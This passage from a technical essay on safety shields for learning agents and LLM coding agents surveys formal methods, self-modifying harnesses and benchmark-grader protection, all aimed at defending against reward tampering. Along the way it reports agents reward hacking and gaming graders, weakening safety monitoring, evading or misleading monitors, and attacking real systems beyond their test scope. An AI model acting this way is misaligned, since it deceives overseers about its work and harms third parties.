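The argument is not circular, because it uses the fact that the shield is intact at one step to show that it will be intact at the next. In *Exo*, Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result about a system that lets a language-model agent rewrite most of the software around it. The system keeps a history that the agent can add to but must not delete from. If protected code handles every operation on the history, and every operation it permits preserves earlier entries, then those entries survive however often the agent replaces the rest of the software.

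The designer may not need the formula. Suppose that in the model, nothing restricts the agent's moves once the shield is off. The solver then has to assign those moves to the environment player, who can move the agent onto a parameter tile. Every state with the shield off is therefore losing, so the solver derives the ban on C5 from the tile formula, much as it derived the tank's limit of 93 litres. A shield whose model leaves out the switch would let the agent step on C5, because that breaks neither the tile formula nor the user formula.

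### Where the argument fails

The assumption about the model fails if the model omits a route to the switch. For example, if the model allowed only the agent to press the switch, the shield would let the agent push the diamond onto C5, as with the overlooked push onto the rock tile. Omitting a route to the switch is worse than most omissions because an agent that finds the route is no longer constrained by any of the formulas, whereas an unlisted route to the rock tile lets it break only one.

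The agent may also affect the shield without taking an action. In the model, a blocked action has no effect, but a shield running on a computer has to read a proposed action before it can block it, and a badly formed proposal might crash the program that reads it. The agent's own computation may use up memory or processor time that the shield needs. Other programs may act for the agent, as GCOS III did for its users, and Anderson counted such a program as an extension of the user. Demski and Garrabrant add that a large environment may contain copies of the agent, and a shield attached to one copy does not filter the actions of another. The agent can also affect the shield through people, since an operator may switch off a shield that keeps blocking honest work.

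Modeling these effects as moves by the environment player does not solve the problem, because if that player can switch the shield off at any moment, no shield exists, just as none exists when a user can correct the agent uninvited. The designers have to remove the effects themselves, for example by running the shield on a separate computer that accepts only short proposals in a fixed format. The formula can then protect the shield against actions, but the designers still have to assume that the separation holds.

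Steps that are harmless on their own can also combine to compromise a shield. Suppose the shield reads a configuration file whenever it starts, and the server restarts it every night. Editing the file doesn't change the running shield, and the restart that loads the edit isn't one of the agent's actions. A shield that only checks whether an action affects it immediately will therefore allow the edit. A shield computed by solving the whole game will block it, because the environment player can cause the restart, but only if the model's states record the file's contents.

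Small losses add up when a gate lets an agent change its own software as long as performance doesn't fall by more than some margin. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, derive the resulting bound. If revision u may increase the error rate on old tasks by at most ε_u, then after revisions s + 1 to k

total increase ≤ ε_{s+1} + … + ε_k

If each revision may raise the error rate by up to 0.05 over its predecessor, ten revisions that all pass can raise it by 0.5. Comparing each new version with the original instead prevents this accumulation. An exact requirement such as G(¬altered) also prevents it, because it allows no margin, but it forbids every improvement to the shield.

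### When the model has to contain the shield

A shield that guards itself needs a model that includes the shield. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent cannot hold a fully detailed model of itself, because the model would have to be as big as the whole agent. The same is true of a shield that looks up its answers in a table. A table of n bits can have 2ⁿ possible contents. A model that distinguished all of them would have at least 2ⁿ states, and the table would need at least one bit for each state. Since n is always smaller than 2ⁿ, no table is large enough.

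The shield in the grid avoids this because its model needs only one extra bit, "altered" or "not altered". While the shield is intact, its behaviour is the strategy the solver is computing, so the model doesn't have to describe it separately. Once the shield is altered, the model assumes worst-case behaviour. The extra bit at most doubles the grid's 255,000 states.

A shield that predicted its own decisions in more detail could run into a paradox. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping a road still under construction when the builders will see the map and build so as to prove it wrong, so that no map can be accurate. A shield would face this problem if it had to predict an agent that could read the prediction and do the opposite. Alshiekh and colleagues' method makes no such prediction, because it allows an action only if it is safe whatever happens next.

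Self-reference is harder to avoid if the shield may approve its own replacement, because it would have to establish that the new shield will allow only safe actions, including safe replacements of itself. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) study agents that accept a change to themselves only if they can find a suitable proof. Fallenstein and Soares warn that such an agent may accept obviously bad changes if its reasoning is so powerful that it becomes inconsistent, and cannot accept even obviously good ones if its reasoning is too weak.

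The obstacle comes from Löb's theorem, which Demski and Garrabrant write as

□(□P → P) → □P

where □P means "P is provable". In words, if a system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, it can already prove P. Let P be the false statement 0 = 1. A system that could prove "if I prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" could also prove 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true, and it cannot prove this about a successor that uses the same rules of proof.

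Finite shields have a simpler solution. The short checker described above can examine a new table without relying on any reasoning by the old or new shield. The designers can then allow the table to change and forbid changes only to the checker and the specification and model it uses.

### Self-modifying systems in 2026

Several systems built in 2026 follow this pattern by letting a language-model agent revise its harness (the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory) while a protected component decides which revisions take effect. Besides Exo, they include the research agent described in *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) and the system presented in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026).

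| | Exo | Infinity Machine | Self-Healing Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent may revise | prompts, tools, memory handling, and its way of improving itself | prompts, tools, skills, and its way of improving itself | rules for its own behaviour |
| What is out of its reach | the history, stored credentials, and the "guardian" that activates revisions | scoring programs, hidden test data, the budget, and the gate | the evaluator, the gate, the replay cases, and the record of accepted rules |
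| What a revision must pass | by default, the new code builds without errors | protected files are identical byte for byte, scores fall by no more than 0.03, and cost rises by no more than half | the original failure improves by at least 0.05, and no replayed case gets worse by 0.05 or more |

The protection covers only what each gate checks. Krentsel and colleagues prove that if Exo's guardian accepts only programs with a given property, every installed program has that property when the guardian installs it. The default guardian checks only that a program builds, which doesn't imply that it works or is safe. They also state that Exo's development configuration leaves much of the system writable, so it doesn't enforce the separation that the proof requires. If a newly installed program hangs, something outside it must have the authority to stop it and start a replacement.

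Exo's core has about 20,000 lines of code, while the part that the agent starts with and can edit has about 1,000. The core is a lot of code to verify completely, though much of it has functions other than guarding. The experiments measured whether self-editing was useful. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday applications, agents with and without the ability to edit their harness both passed 96.9% of the held-out tasks, and the self-editing agents cost 61% less to run. These results don't show how well the guardian would withstand an agent trying to get past it.

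Ganesan's rule for dividing the Infinity Machine lets the agent edit anything it could legitimately want to change, except what would let it change its own grade. The gate also holds any revision that raises the score by more than 0.3 for human review, a sensible precaution because a sudden large gain may be a sign of cheating. In practice, the gate judged only one playbook that the system had written for itself, and rejected it because of its cost. Agents exploited lenient scoring programs four times, usually within one round of the search, even though they could not edit those programs. In another run, an agent wrote a score that pointed in the wrong direction, and none of the system's checks caught the mistake.

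Tayebati and colleagues provide the most evidence about what a gate catches. In 16 pairs of runs, each with and without the harness, the harness rejected 383 rules after replaying earlier sessions. Of these, 211 (55%) fixed the failure that prompted them but worsened something that had worked before. A gate that checked only the original failure would have accepted all 211. The harness also retests the whole set of active rules on its stored cases, because rules that are harmless separately can do damage together.

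This gate is designed for reliability and would protect a shield poorly. A new rule can influence the agent while the gate is still testing it, so a rule that disabled a safeguard could do damage before the gate rejected it. Each test also replays at most five sessions, which is too few to prove much under Wei and colleagues' analysis. For 20 rounds with five candidates each, their formula requires each accepted revision to reduce the measured error rate by more than 0.12 on 1,000 fresh tasks to give 95% confidence that none increases the average error rate. With five tasks, the required reduction would be 1.74, which is impossible because error rates lie between 0 and 1.

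Tayebati and colleagues also say they assume a non-adversarial agent. Their harness does not defend against an agent that bypasses the rule workspace, stores its behaviour somewhere else, manipulates the evaluator, or writes a rule whose harm the metrics do not measure. An agent can violate this assumption without being hostile. In October 2026, ABC News reported two cases in which, according to OpenAI, agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring.

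People may lose the ability to correct an agent even if its shield stays intact. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) describes a learner that receives both task rewards and human corrections. It gradually edits its learning rule until corrections have almost no effect, but still performs well and passes behavioural tests. None of these edits changes the shield, so G(¬altered) permits them all. Designers can extend the formula to cover the part of the learning rule that handles corrections, but they must then decide which changes to that part the agent may still make.

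## Finding tampering routes that the model leaves out

The argument that a shield can guard itself assumes that the model predicts every change an action can cause. Alshiekh and colleagues' correctness theorem makes a similar assumption about the whole environment, and their method includes an explicit rule for when that assumption is false.

### Behaviour outside the model counts as a win

The safe states of the safety game, F_game, include the set

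Q × (Q_M \ F_M)

which contains every state in which the environment has done something that the abstraction rules out, even if the specification has failed as well.

If these states did not count as safe, no shield could exist for the water tank. The environment player could report that the level had jumped from 50 litres to 100 in one second, and no valve setting would prevent that. Under the rule, the environment player cannot win with this move, so the solver only has to find a strategy for behaviour that the designers consider possible.

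Alshiekh and colleagues merge all these states into a single "paradise state", from which the system player always wins. Every action in the paradise state leads back to it, so the shield now allows every action. The shield stays in this state even if the environment goes back to normal.

Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, use a similar rule for systems such as cars, whose motion they describe with differential equations. Their method allows action u in state sᵢ if

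CM(u, sᵢ) ∨ ¬MM(sᵢ₋₁, uᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

CM is true if a controller proved safe could choose u. MM is true if the last change of state fits the model. If it does not, the agent may take any action. This check covers only the latest change, so the restrictions return once the car behaves as modelled again.

The rule does little harm if the model is rarely wrong and the agent has no incentive to make it wrong, but an agent has that incentive when it can gain reward through behaviour outside the model.

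### Three policies on the grid

Suppose the rocks-and-diamonds grid has a loose wire behind the wall at C1. Whenever the agent walks into that wall, the rock parameter flips. The designers don't know this, so in their model, walking into the wall only leaves the agent where it is. The shield enforces the tile and user formulas, and the agent chooses among three policies, which all begin by visiting the user.

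| Policy after the visit | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step | Is the route in the model? | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring in the diamond | 1 | 1 | yes | allows it |
| Step on the rock tile, then bring in everything | 3 | −1 | yes | blocks it |
| Walk into the wall, then bring in everything | 3 | −1 | no | allows it |

An agent that maximises observed reward walks into the wall. It never stands on a tile, and it brings nothing into the goal area before visiting the user, so both formulas hold at every step. The model predicts every position the agent takes, so the shield never enters the paradise state. The designers' proof is correct and the log contains no violations, but the agent does worse than one that stands still.

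A label for changed parameters would expose the bump, but it would not help under Alshiekh and colleagues' rule. In the model, walking into a wall cannot change a parameter, so a bump that did change one would send the shield into the paradise state, where it would let the agent step on the tiles as well. The designers would have to replace the rule with an alarm and a fallback.

Blocking most of the routes protects much less against an optimiser than against accidents. Suppose there are 100 ways to tamper and get a reward of 3, and the shield blocks 99 of them. An agent that stumbled on them at random would tamper about a hundredth as often as before, but an optimal learner would use the remaining route every time and still earn 3.

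Real learners are not optimal, so even an incomplete list of tampering routes can delay tampering. If the unlisted route needs ten particular moves in a row, an agent choosing among four directions at random will make them about once in a million attempts. But an agent that can work out how its environment works may find the route without relying on chance.

### Making the model more cautious

The simplest remedy is to include more behaviour in the abstraction than the designers expect. In the tank, for example, they could assume an inflow of up to 3 litres a second instead of 2. Three seconds of inflow could then add 9 litres, so the shield would forbid opening the valve above 90 litres instead of 93. This slightly stricter limit is worth accepting for protection against a faulty pump.

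But widening the range doesn't account for a second pipe that leaks into the tank while the valve is shut. If the designers add that possibility, and the leak can exceed the outflow, the environment player can make the tank overflow whatever the agent does, so there is no winning region. The same happens in the grid if the model allows that any move might change a parameter.

Designers can be more selective by treating an action as possible tampering until they have tested it. In the grid, this would have stopped the agent from walking into walls without blocking the honest route, which never requires it. On a real computer, though, honest work may need many actions that nobody has fully tested. Designers also have to think of an action as distinct from others before they can mark it as untested. A model with a single action called "write a file" does not distinguish an ordinary file from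 one that the grader reads.

### Detecting a failed assumption and repairing the shield

A program can also check the model's assumptions while the agent is running. In the grid, the correct reward is never more than 1, because there is only one diamond and each rock in the goal area subtracts a point. A reward of 2 or 3 proves that something has gone wrong, even if no sensor monitors the parameters. This check would catch every kind of tampering that earns more reward in the long run than the agent could get without tampering. However, designers need to know the highest reward possible without tampering, and for harder tasks they usually don't.

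Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, go further and repair the shield when an assumption fails. They write specifications in GR(1), a fragment of temporal logic in which a set of assumptions about the environment implies a set of guarantees about the system. Solving the resulting game takes polynomial time. When a checker observes a violated assumption, it pauses the agent and starts a repair:

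1. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened.
2. A solver checks whether a controller could still meet all the guarantees.
3. If not, the solver produces a strategy by which the environment could force a failure, and the learning program uses it to weaken the guarantees.
4. The solver computes a new shield.

One of their tests uses a mine pump. The controller must pump when the water is high and must not pump when there is methane, because pumping could cause an explosion:

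- G(highwater → X pump)
- G(methane → X ¬pump)

The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. In deployment they do, and the two guarantees then conflict. The repair removes the assumption and changes the first guarantee to G((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump).

The table gives results after deployment. "Success" means meeting the repaired guarantees, and rewards closer to zero are better.

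| Controller | Success | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learning agent, no shield | 0% | −672 |
| Learning agent, fixed shield that lets any action through when none is safe | 0% | −747 |
| Learning agent, adaptive shield | 100% | −765 |
| Fixed controller computed from the repaired specification | 100% | −1,018 |

The fixed shield had a perfect record in training, where the assumption held.

The second test was the submarine game Seaquest. In the shield's model, oxygen fell by one unit per step, but in the test it fell twice as fast once it reached 48 units. With the original shield, the submarine ran out of oxygen in every test episode. The adaptive shield prevented this in all of them and averaged 59 points, against 76 for a shield with the correct oxygen model from the start. The repair kept the guarantee about oxygen but dropped two goals for rescuing divers, because reaching them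 was no longer certain.

In both tests, the labels showed that the assumption had failed, and the agent had not caused the failure. With tampering, the labels may not show the failure, and the agent may have caused it. The checker would miss the loose wire unless the labels included the parameters or the reward. If they did, a good repair would add "walking into the wall" to the actions that change a parameter, and the new shield would block it. But by then the agent has already flipped the parameter, and the formulas don't require it to visit the user again, so it would keep earning 3 per step under the repaired shield. A repair for reward tampering therefore also has to restore the reward machinery and discard the rewards the agent earned in the meantime.

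It would be worse if the learning program simply deleted the assumption about what can change a parameter, because the environment player could then change one at any time. No controller could guarantee that only the user makes changes, so the repair procedure would respond to the agent's tampering by weakening that guarantee, which would permit the tampering. Designers can avoid this by marking some guarantees as ones that the program may never weaken, and stopping the agent if no shield can meet them. Georgescu and colleagues make a similar judgement for the mine, where they treat pumping in methane as the greater danger.

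Some assumptions can also be false without failing at an identifiable moment. When Georgescu and colleagues required the controller to eventually clear high water, they had to assume that the methane would repeatedly disappear for at least two steps. No finite run can disprove this, so the checker can only warn that the wait has been long. Nor can a finite run disprove the assumption that a user will eventually return to correct the agent.

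### Staying safe under several models

Designers can start with several models instead of waiting for one to fail. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) gives the agent a finite set of candidate models, each with a controller proved safe for that model. The agent may take only actions that are safe under every candidate. After each step, it discards the candidates that conflict with what it has observed, so the restrictions loosen as it learns.

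They prove by induction that the system stays safe if one of the original candidates is accurate. The accurate model never conflicts with an observation, so it is never discarded, and every action the agent takes is therefore safe under that model.

In a test with a simulated car following another car, the acceleration differed from the expected value by an unknown factor. The new method had no collisions in 1,000 training episodes, while the same researchers' 2018 method had 204.

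They also describe an agent that chooses experiments to rule out wrong models. It eventually identifies the accurate model if, in every state, each wrong candidate can be ruled out by an action that is safe under all the candidates. This condition tends to fail for tampering. Suppose the designers of the grid consider two models, one in which the wall is harmless and one in which walking into it flips the parameter. Only walking into the wall can show which model is right, and that is unsafe under the second model. The agent never finds out, which does not hinder it in this case. If the suspect action were pushing the diamond into the goal area, the agent could neither test its suspicion nor do its job.

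The theorem also doesn't cover cases where every candidate is wrong. If the observations eventually contradict all of them, the set becomes empty, and every action is then "safe under all the remaining candidates". Taken literally, the published algorithm would allow any action, as a shield does in the paradise state. An implementation should stop the agent instead.

### Searching for routes before deployment

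All these methods work better if the designers know more of the routes in advance. Ordinary testing finds common problems but can easily miss rare ones. A failure that occurs in 0.3% of trials has about a 74% chance of not appearing in the first 100. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 agents on a simple navigation task. None of the best five collided with anything in 100 random trials, but a verification program, which searches all possible inputs to a neural network, found inputs that would make each of them collide.

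Corsi and colleagues were looking for collisions, which are easy to define. A search for tampering routes has to find effects that the designers have not imagined. It must use the real system or a faithful copy, because a search of the model can only find what the designers put there. On the grid, a program could place the agent and the objects in each of the 127,512 possible arrangements, try all four moves, and compare the reward parameters before and after each move. This would take about 510,000 trials and would reveal the loose wire.

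This search would miss a route that needs several steps and has no visible effect on the positions along the way, like the bug in *Super Mario*. From a single starting state, the number of possible sequences grows from about a million for ten moves to about a trillion for 20. The search would also miss anything outside the part of the system that the program compares. If the program compares the parameters but not the camera, the search will not find a way to cover the lens.

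Alternatively, designers can have an agent search for tampering routes by training it without a shield in a sealed copy of the system, rewarding it as usual, and inspecting any policy that earns suspiciously high reward. This agent applies the same optimisation pressure that the deployed agent will. Finding no routes doesn't prove that none exist, because a stronger agent or a longer search might find one. The safety of the search also depends on how well the copy is sealed.

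### A test environment that was connected to the internet

In 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that some of its test environments were not sealed off from the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside partner whose environment it was, knew this.

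The review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents, which involved six runs and three real organisations:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its simulated target but found a real company with the same name. It extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems.
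- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Although these models were not tampering with a reward, the incidents show what happens when everyone relies on a boundary that does not exist. Nobody had to attack the boundary, whereas in an OpenAI incident that month, models escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The testers believed that no action could reach the outside world, so they were not watching for actions that did. Anthropic says that checking every internet path beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed the activity, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

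Anthropic's first review missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the company reported in September. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. It also acknowledged that its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no solution within its intended limits, and that the tests probably had other gaps.

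In July, Anthropic had said that the models attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise. After further experiments, it concluded in the September report that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. When researchers showed individual outputs from the Mythos 5 run to fresh copies of the same model, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. When the researchers edited the transcript to make this clearer, the original run's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

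Designers of run-time checks should therefore not rely on the agent to report that an assumption has failed, particularly if the report would end its task. A monitor that reads the agent's explanations can make the same error as the agent. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. A test connection to an outside address would have shown whether that was true without relying on the model.

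An agent may cross a boundary even when it knows where the boundary is. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and Mythos 5 still took unauthorised actions. A shield with a correct model of the environment could have blocked those actions, but only if someone had also specified which ones were unauthorised.

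### The dispute over world models

The main dispute in a broader debate is also whether anyone can build a good enough model. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Their approach combines a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. A shield is a small example of this approach, with an abstraction as the world model and a temporal formula as the specification.

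In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the real world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to fully specified systems of rules and symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of such rules.

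Supporters answer that a guarantee can be useful without a completely accurate world model, as in cryptography and aircraft control. They add that a system can monitor for signs that its model is wrong and switch to a safe mode. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, replied to critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A commenter on that reply calls such monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

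That comment leaves out the fact that a shield's guarantee holds only if its abstraction is accurate, which a monitor can check. Shields and monitors are useful together, although a monitor can catch only failures it can observe. Hatfield-Dodds's objection is stronger, because neither a proof nor a monitor would have exposed the loose wire if nobody had thought to record the parameters. But threat modelling also produces a list, and an optimiser can exploit whatever is missing from it.

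Designers can change the part of the world that produces the reward until a simple model fits it, rather than model the whole world. If the reward program runs on a separate computer and accepts only one kind of input, the model needs to cover little more than that input and the separation, and engineers can test both. This works best when a program can judge the task. When people judge it, their opinions are part of the mechanism that sets the reward. In another comment on Ammann's reply, a reader asks how anyone would produce "a sound overapproximation of human psychology", meaning a model that includes every way a person might react. A shield that stops the agent from manipulating human judges would need such a model, and it would also have to leave some things the agent could say.

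## Applying the method to language-model agents and their graders

Coding agents are good candidates for a protected reward, because a program can often grade their work and engineers control the computers involved. The agent receives a task and a workspace, usually a container (an isolated set of files and processes on a larger machine). It reads files, runs commands and writes code there, then submits its work. A grader runs tests or other checks on the submission, and the surrounding software records a score, which may be a benchmark result or a reward used to train the agent.

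Each part of this path has a counterpart in the formal model, but some of the matches are loose.

| Part of the path | Counterpart in the model | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | the task state, plus any reward machinery within reach | nobody can list everything in it that might affect the score |
| Tool call, such as a shell command | action | one command can start a program that does many things |
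| Submission | the task state that reward may depend on | it may contain code, which then runs as part of the grader |
| Grader | implemented reward function | it includes libraries, settings and test tools as well as test files |
| Recorded score | observed reward | the software may read it from the wrong place, or count a crash as a pass |
| Logs of files, commands and network requests | labels | a log can show that the agent downloaded a file, but not that the file contained the answers |

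Tool calls are far more varied than the four moves in the rocks-and-diamonds grid. BenchShield, a system by Zheng and colleagues that protects benchmark scores, breaks each shell command down into the files and network addresses it uses. If it can't interpret a command, it treats the command as unknown and does not certify the run.

Submitted code is a further problem because it runs after the agent's last action, when a shield has no actions left to block. A shield on tool calls would have to determine what the code will do before the code runs, and no program can do that for all possible code.

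### Temporal rules on tool calls

Several systems already check tool calls against rules before the calls take effect. Their developers mostly wanted to enforce company policies or prevent accidents, but the same checks could protect a grader.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a language for rules that each have a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, before a bank transfer, if the recipient is not a family member, the agent must ask the user to confirm. Hand-written rules stopped over 90% of unsafe code executions and all hazardous actions by agents controlling robots, adding milliseconds of delay. For the robot agents, rules written by OpenAI's o1 model missed about 29% of the hazards, though 95.56% of their alarms were correct. AgentSpec does not compute a winning region, so whoever writes the rules has to foresee which early steps will make a later violation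 unavoidable.

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, come closer to a shield in Alshiekh and colleagues' sense. Language models translate a written manual into temporal logic, and a program turns the formulas into a game between the agent and its environment and solves it. One rule in their travel-booking example is

¬(train ∨ flight) W checked

which means that the agent may not book a train or a flight until it has checked the distance. It has the same form as the grid's user formula, which keeps the goal area empty until the agent visits the user.

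MENTOR can also handle some "eventually" requirements, because a run ends when the agent makes a "done" call. If the agent still has to book something, the shield blocks that call and suggests a useful next step. On three benchmarks covering eight kinds of work, small open models with this shield complied more often than commercial models without one.

The game's solution is only as good as the formulas. One language model writes them, another writes example runs and marks each as compliant or not, and the process repeats until the two agree or it reaches a limit. Anand and colleagues say that agreement is evidence of consistency but does not prove that the formulas capture every requirement.

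Other systems apply temporal rules at different points. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) enforces them as the agent generates each tool call. *AgentLTL* (2026) uses one rule language both to block calls and to evaluate finished runs. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes CaMeLoT, which checks an agent's whole plan before any of it runs.

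All such rules depend on labels, and some labels require judgement. MENTOR uses a language model to translate text from tools into labels. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *SHIELDAGENT*, use GPT-4o to extract temporal rules from policy documents, then use models and other tools to decide which statements in those rules are true. They found that treating every rule as absolute could cause many false alarms, so they give each rule a weight and allow an action if

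P(action taken) − P(action not taken) ≥ ε

Each P is higher when the situation satisfies more of the heavily weighted rules, and ε sets how strict the guard is. An action can therefore break one rule and still go ahead if other rules outweigh the broken one, which a shield would never allow.

ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of the broken rules on its developers' benchmark and wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe runs. The developers also tested it on live web tasks, measuring the share of successfully completed tasks that complied with policy. On GitLab, a site for software projects, that share rose from 22.8% to 50.7%, so about half of the successful runs still broke a policy.

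The attacks in the benchmark were designed to mislead the agent, not the guard, ShieldAgent. An agent optimizing for a higher grade could gain by misleading the guard, and it writes much of the text that the guard reads. In Ray's experiments, a short false claim of approval made most judges miss far more malicious instructions, which suggests that this could work. A label such as "the agent wrote to a grader file" is safer if it comes from the operating system than from a model's reading of the agent's account.

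### How exposed graders are

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to look for ways to cheat a benchmark. It maps how the grader works, searches for eight kinds of flaw, and builds an exploit to confirm them. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to the model being evaluated.

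BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. It got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. In the coding benchmark SWE-bench, for example, the tests ran in a container that still held files the agent had created, and one such file could change the results the test tool reported. These exploits show what an agent could do, but not how often ordinary agents would do it.

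The same researchers used BenchJack in a loop that alternates between finding exploits and patching them. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, this reduced the share of hackable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%. But BenchJack was the only attacker used, so a different attacker might still find exploits that it missed.

### BenchShield's model of a benchmark run

BenchShield starts from a model of how a score comes about, written in TLA+, a language for describing systems that change step by step. A run passes through setup, the agent's work, the handoff of the submission, grading, collection of the score, and release of results. The model leaves out individual system operations and records only events that could affect the score:

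- a resource becomes visible to someone
- someone changes a resource
- a declared object passes from the agent to the grader
- the grader runs on a set of inputs
- the software reads a score from some source
- the software releases a log or other feedback

Zheng and colleagues state six structural rules over these events and a seventh requirement about meaning.

| Rule | Requirement | Example of a violation |
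|---|---|---|
| I1, observation | the agent cannot see protected material | it finds the reference answers |
| I2, authority | the agent cannot control anything that belongs to grading | it changes the test settings |
| I3, handoff | only declared objects pass from the agent to the grader | an extra file affects the tests |
| I4, provenance | the score comes from the trusted grader | the software reads a score that the agent wrote |
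| I5, failure | a crash or malformed result never counts as a pass | the grader crashes and awards full marks |
| I6, release and reset | feedback and leftover files reveal nothing protected | files from one run help the next |
| I7, meaning | a passing result means what the designers intended | the tests pass but the task is not done |

A model checker confirmed that safe configurations of the model never break the structural rules, that the agent can still earn a reward honestly, and that unsafe configurations produce counterexamples. This verifies the model but does not show that a real container hides the files it should.

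Each structural rule applies to a single run. Leftovers from an earlier run count as a violation only if they appear in the current run. The requirement for an honest route applies to the set of possible runs, so BenchShield checks it in advance and with sample runs. No rule compares the rewards of two runs. Zheng and colleagues also say their claim does not cover noninterference between the separate roles in a multi-agent benchmark.

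For each task, a configuration file lists the owner of each resource and what the agent may submit. Before a run, BenchShield uses taint tracking to follow the agent's control, protected information, failures, and leftover state through every operation the task allows. Any path from one of these to a forbidden place is a possible exploit. During the run, BenchShield compares logged events with the rules. Language-model auditors handle questions of meaning and can flag a run, but they cannot delete a recorded event.

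Each run gets one of four verdicts: "checked", "vector exposed" (the task has a possible exploit, but there is no evidence that the agent used it), "agent violation", or "inconclusive".

In the two Terminal-Bench 3 runs described earlier, one agent switched off part of a proof checker and another downloaded hidden answers. These runs show why the seventh requirement is needed. The first agent broke a structural boundary, but the second submitted an ordinary data file of the right kind through the only permitted route.

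Zheng and colleagues say in one place that the download breached no structural boundary and in another that it violated I1. It violates I1 only if someone has declared the public copy of the answers off limits. Their example configuration does this, but software still has to recognise the downloaded file as the answers. The submission itself passes every structural check either way.

### What BenchShield detects and misses

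To find out how agents cheat, Zheng and colleagues selected 456 runs with complete records from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks. Three annotators reviewed each run. They found 419 episodes of reward hacking across 314 runs (69%). This percentage does not estimate how often agents cheat, because the collection is selective and includes exploits that researchers deliberately elicited.

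Agents typically worked honestly before trying to cheat. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run and the median first success at 76%, so a check only at the start or only at the end could easily miss the exploit. Many exploits combined several violations. For example, an agent might gain control of a trusted file and then use it to make the grader accept a failure. Rules that cover only the recorded score would detect such an exploit late, if at all.

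The table compares how many of the known exploit routes BenchShield and BenchJack found from the task files alone, combining five trials of each.

| Benchmark | BenchJack | BenchShield |
|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 25% | 88% |
| ClawsBench | 94% | 100% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 23% | 77% |

This comparison favours BenchShield somewhat, because Zheng and colleagues had to translate BenchJack's findings into their own categories. It also counts a route as found if the tool identified every rule the exploit broke. When the tool had to identify the specific channel as well, BenchShield found only 43–78% of routes.

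They then tested the run-time checks on 144 runs.

| Type of run | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official solution | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest run on a task with a known exploit | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Replayed exploit | 50 | 2 | 8 |

Of the 126 runs that received a definite verdict, 96% received the right one, and no exploit received "checked". The figure falls to 84% if inconclusive results count as failures. The honest runs were either official solutions or runs by agents guided by them, so ordinary honest work might cause more false alarms. In a separate test on 40 runs, a language model given only the task, transcript and outcome was right 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

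BenchShield's structural checks missed exploits inside permitted submissions. In one run, the agent had to write a program that decides whether mathematical answers are equivalent. Its program instead looked up the verdict the tests expected, and the agent invented the accompanying results. In another, the submitted program made a simulated robot almost weightless when the grader ran it, so nearly any movement would pass. The agent had written only to permitted files in both cases. A language-model auditor that read the submissions caught both exploits.

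An analysis of the task files also cannot find flaws in the software that runs the task. One agent placed a file in a locked output folder by using an unprotected service that managed its container. The grader rejected the file, so the agent gained nothing, but other benchmarks on the same platform had the same weakness.

### Where the grader should run

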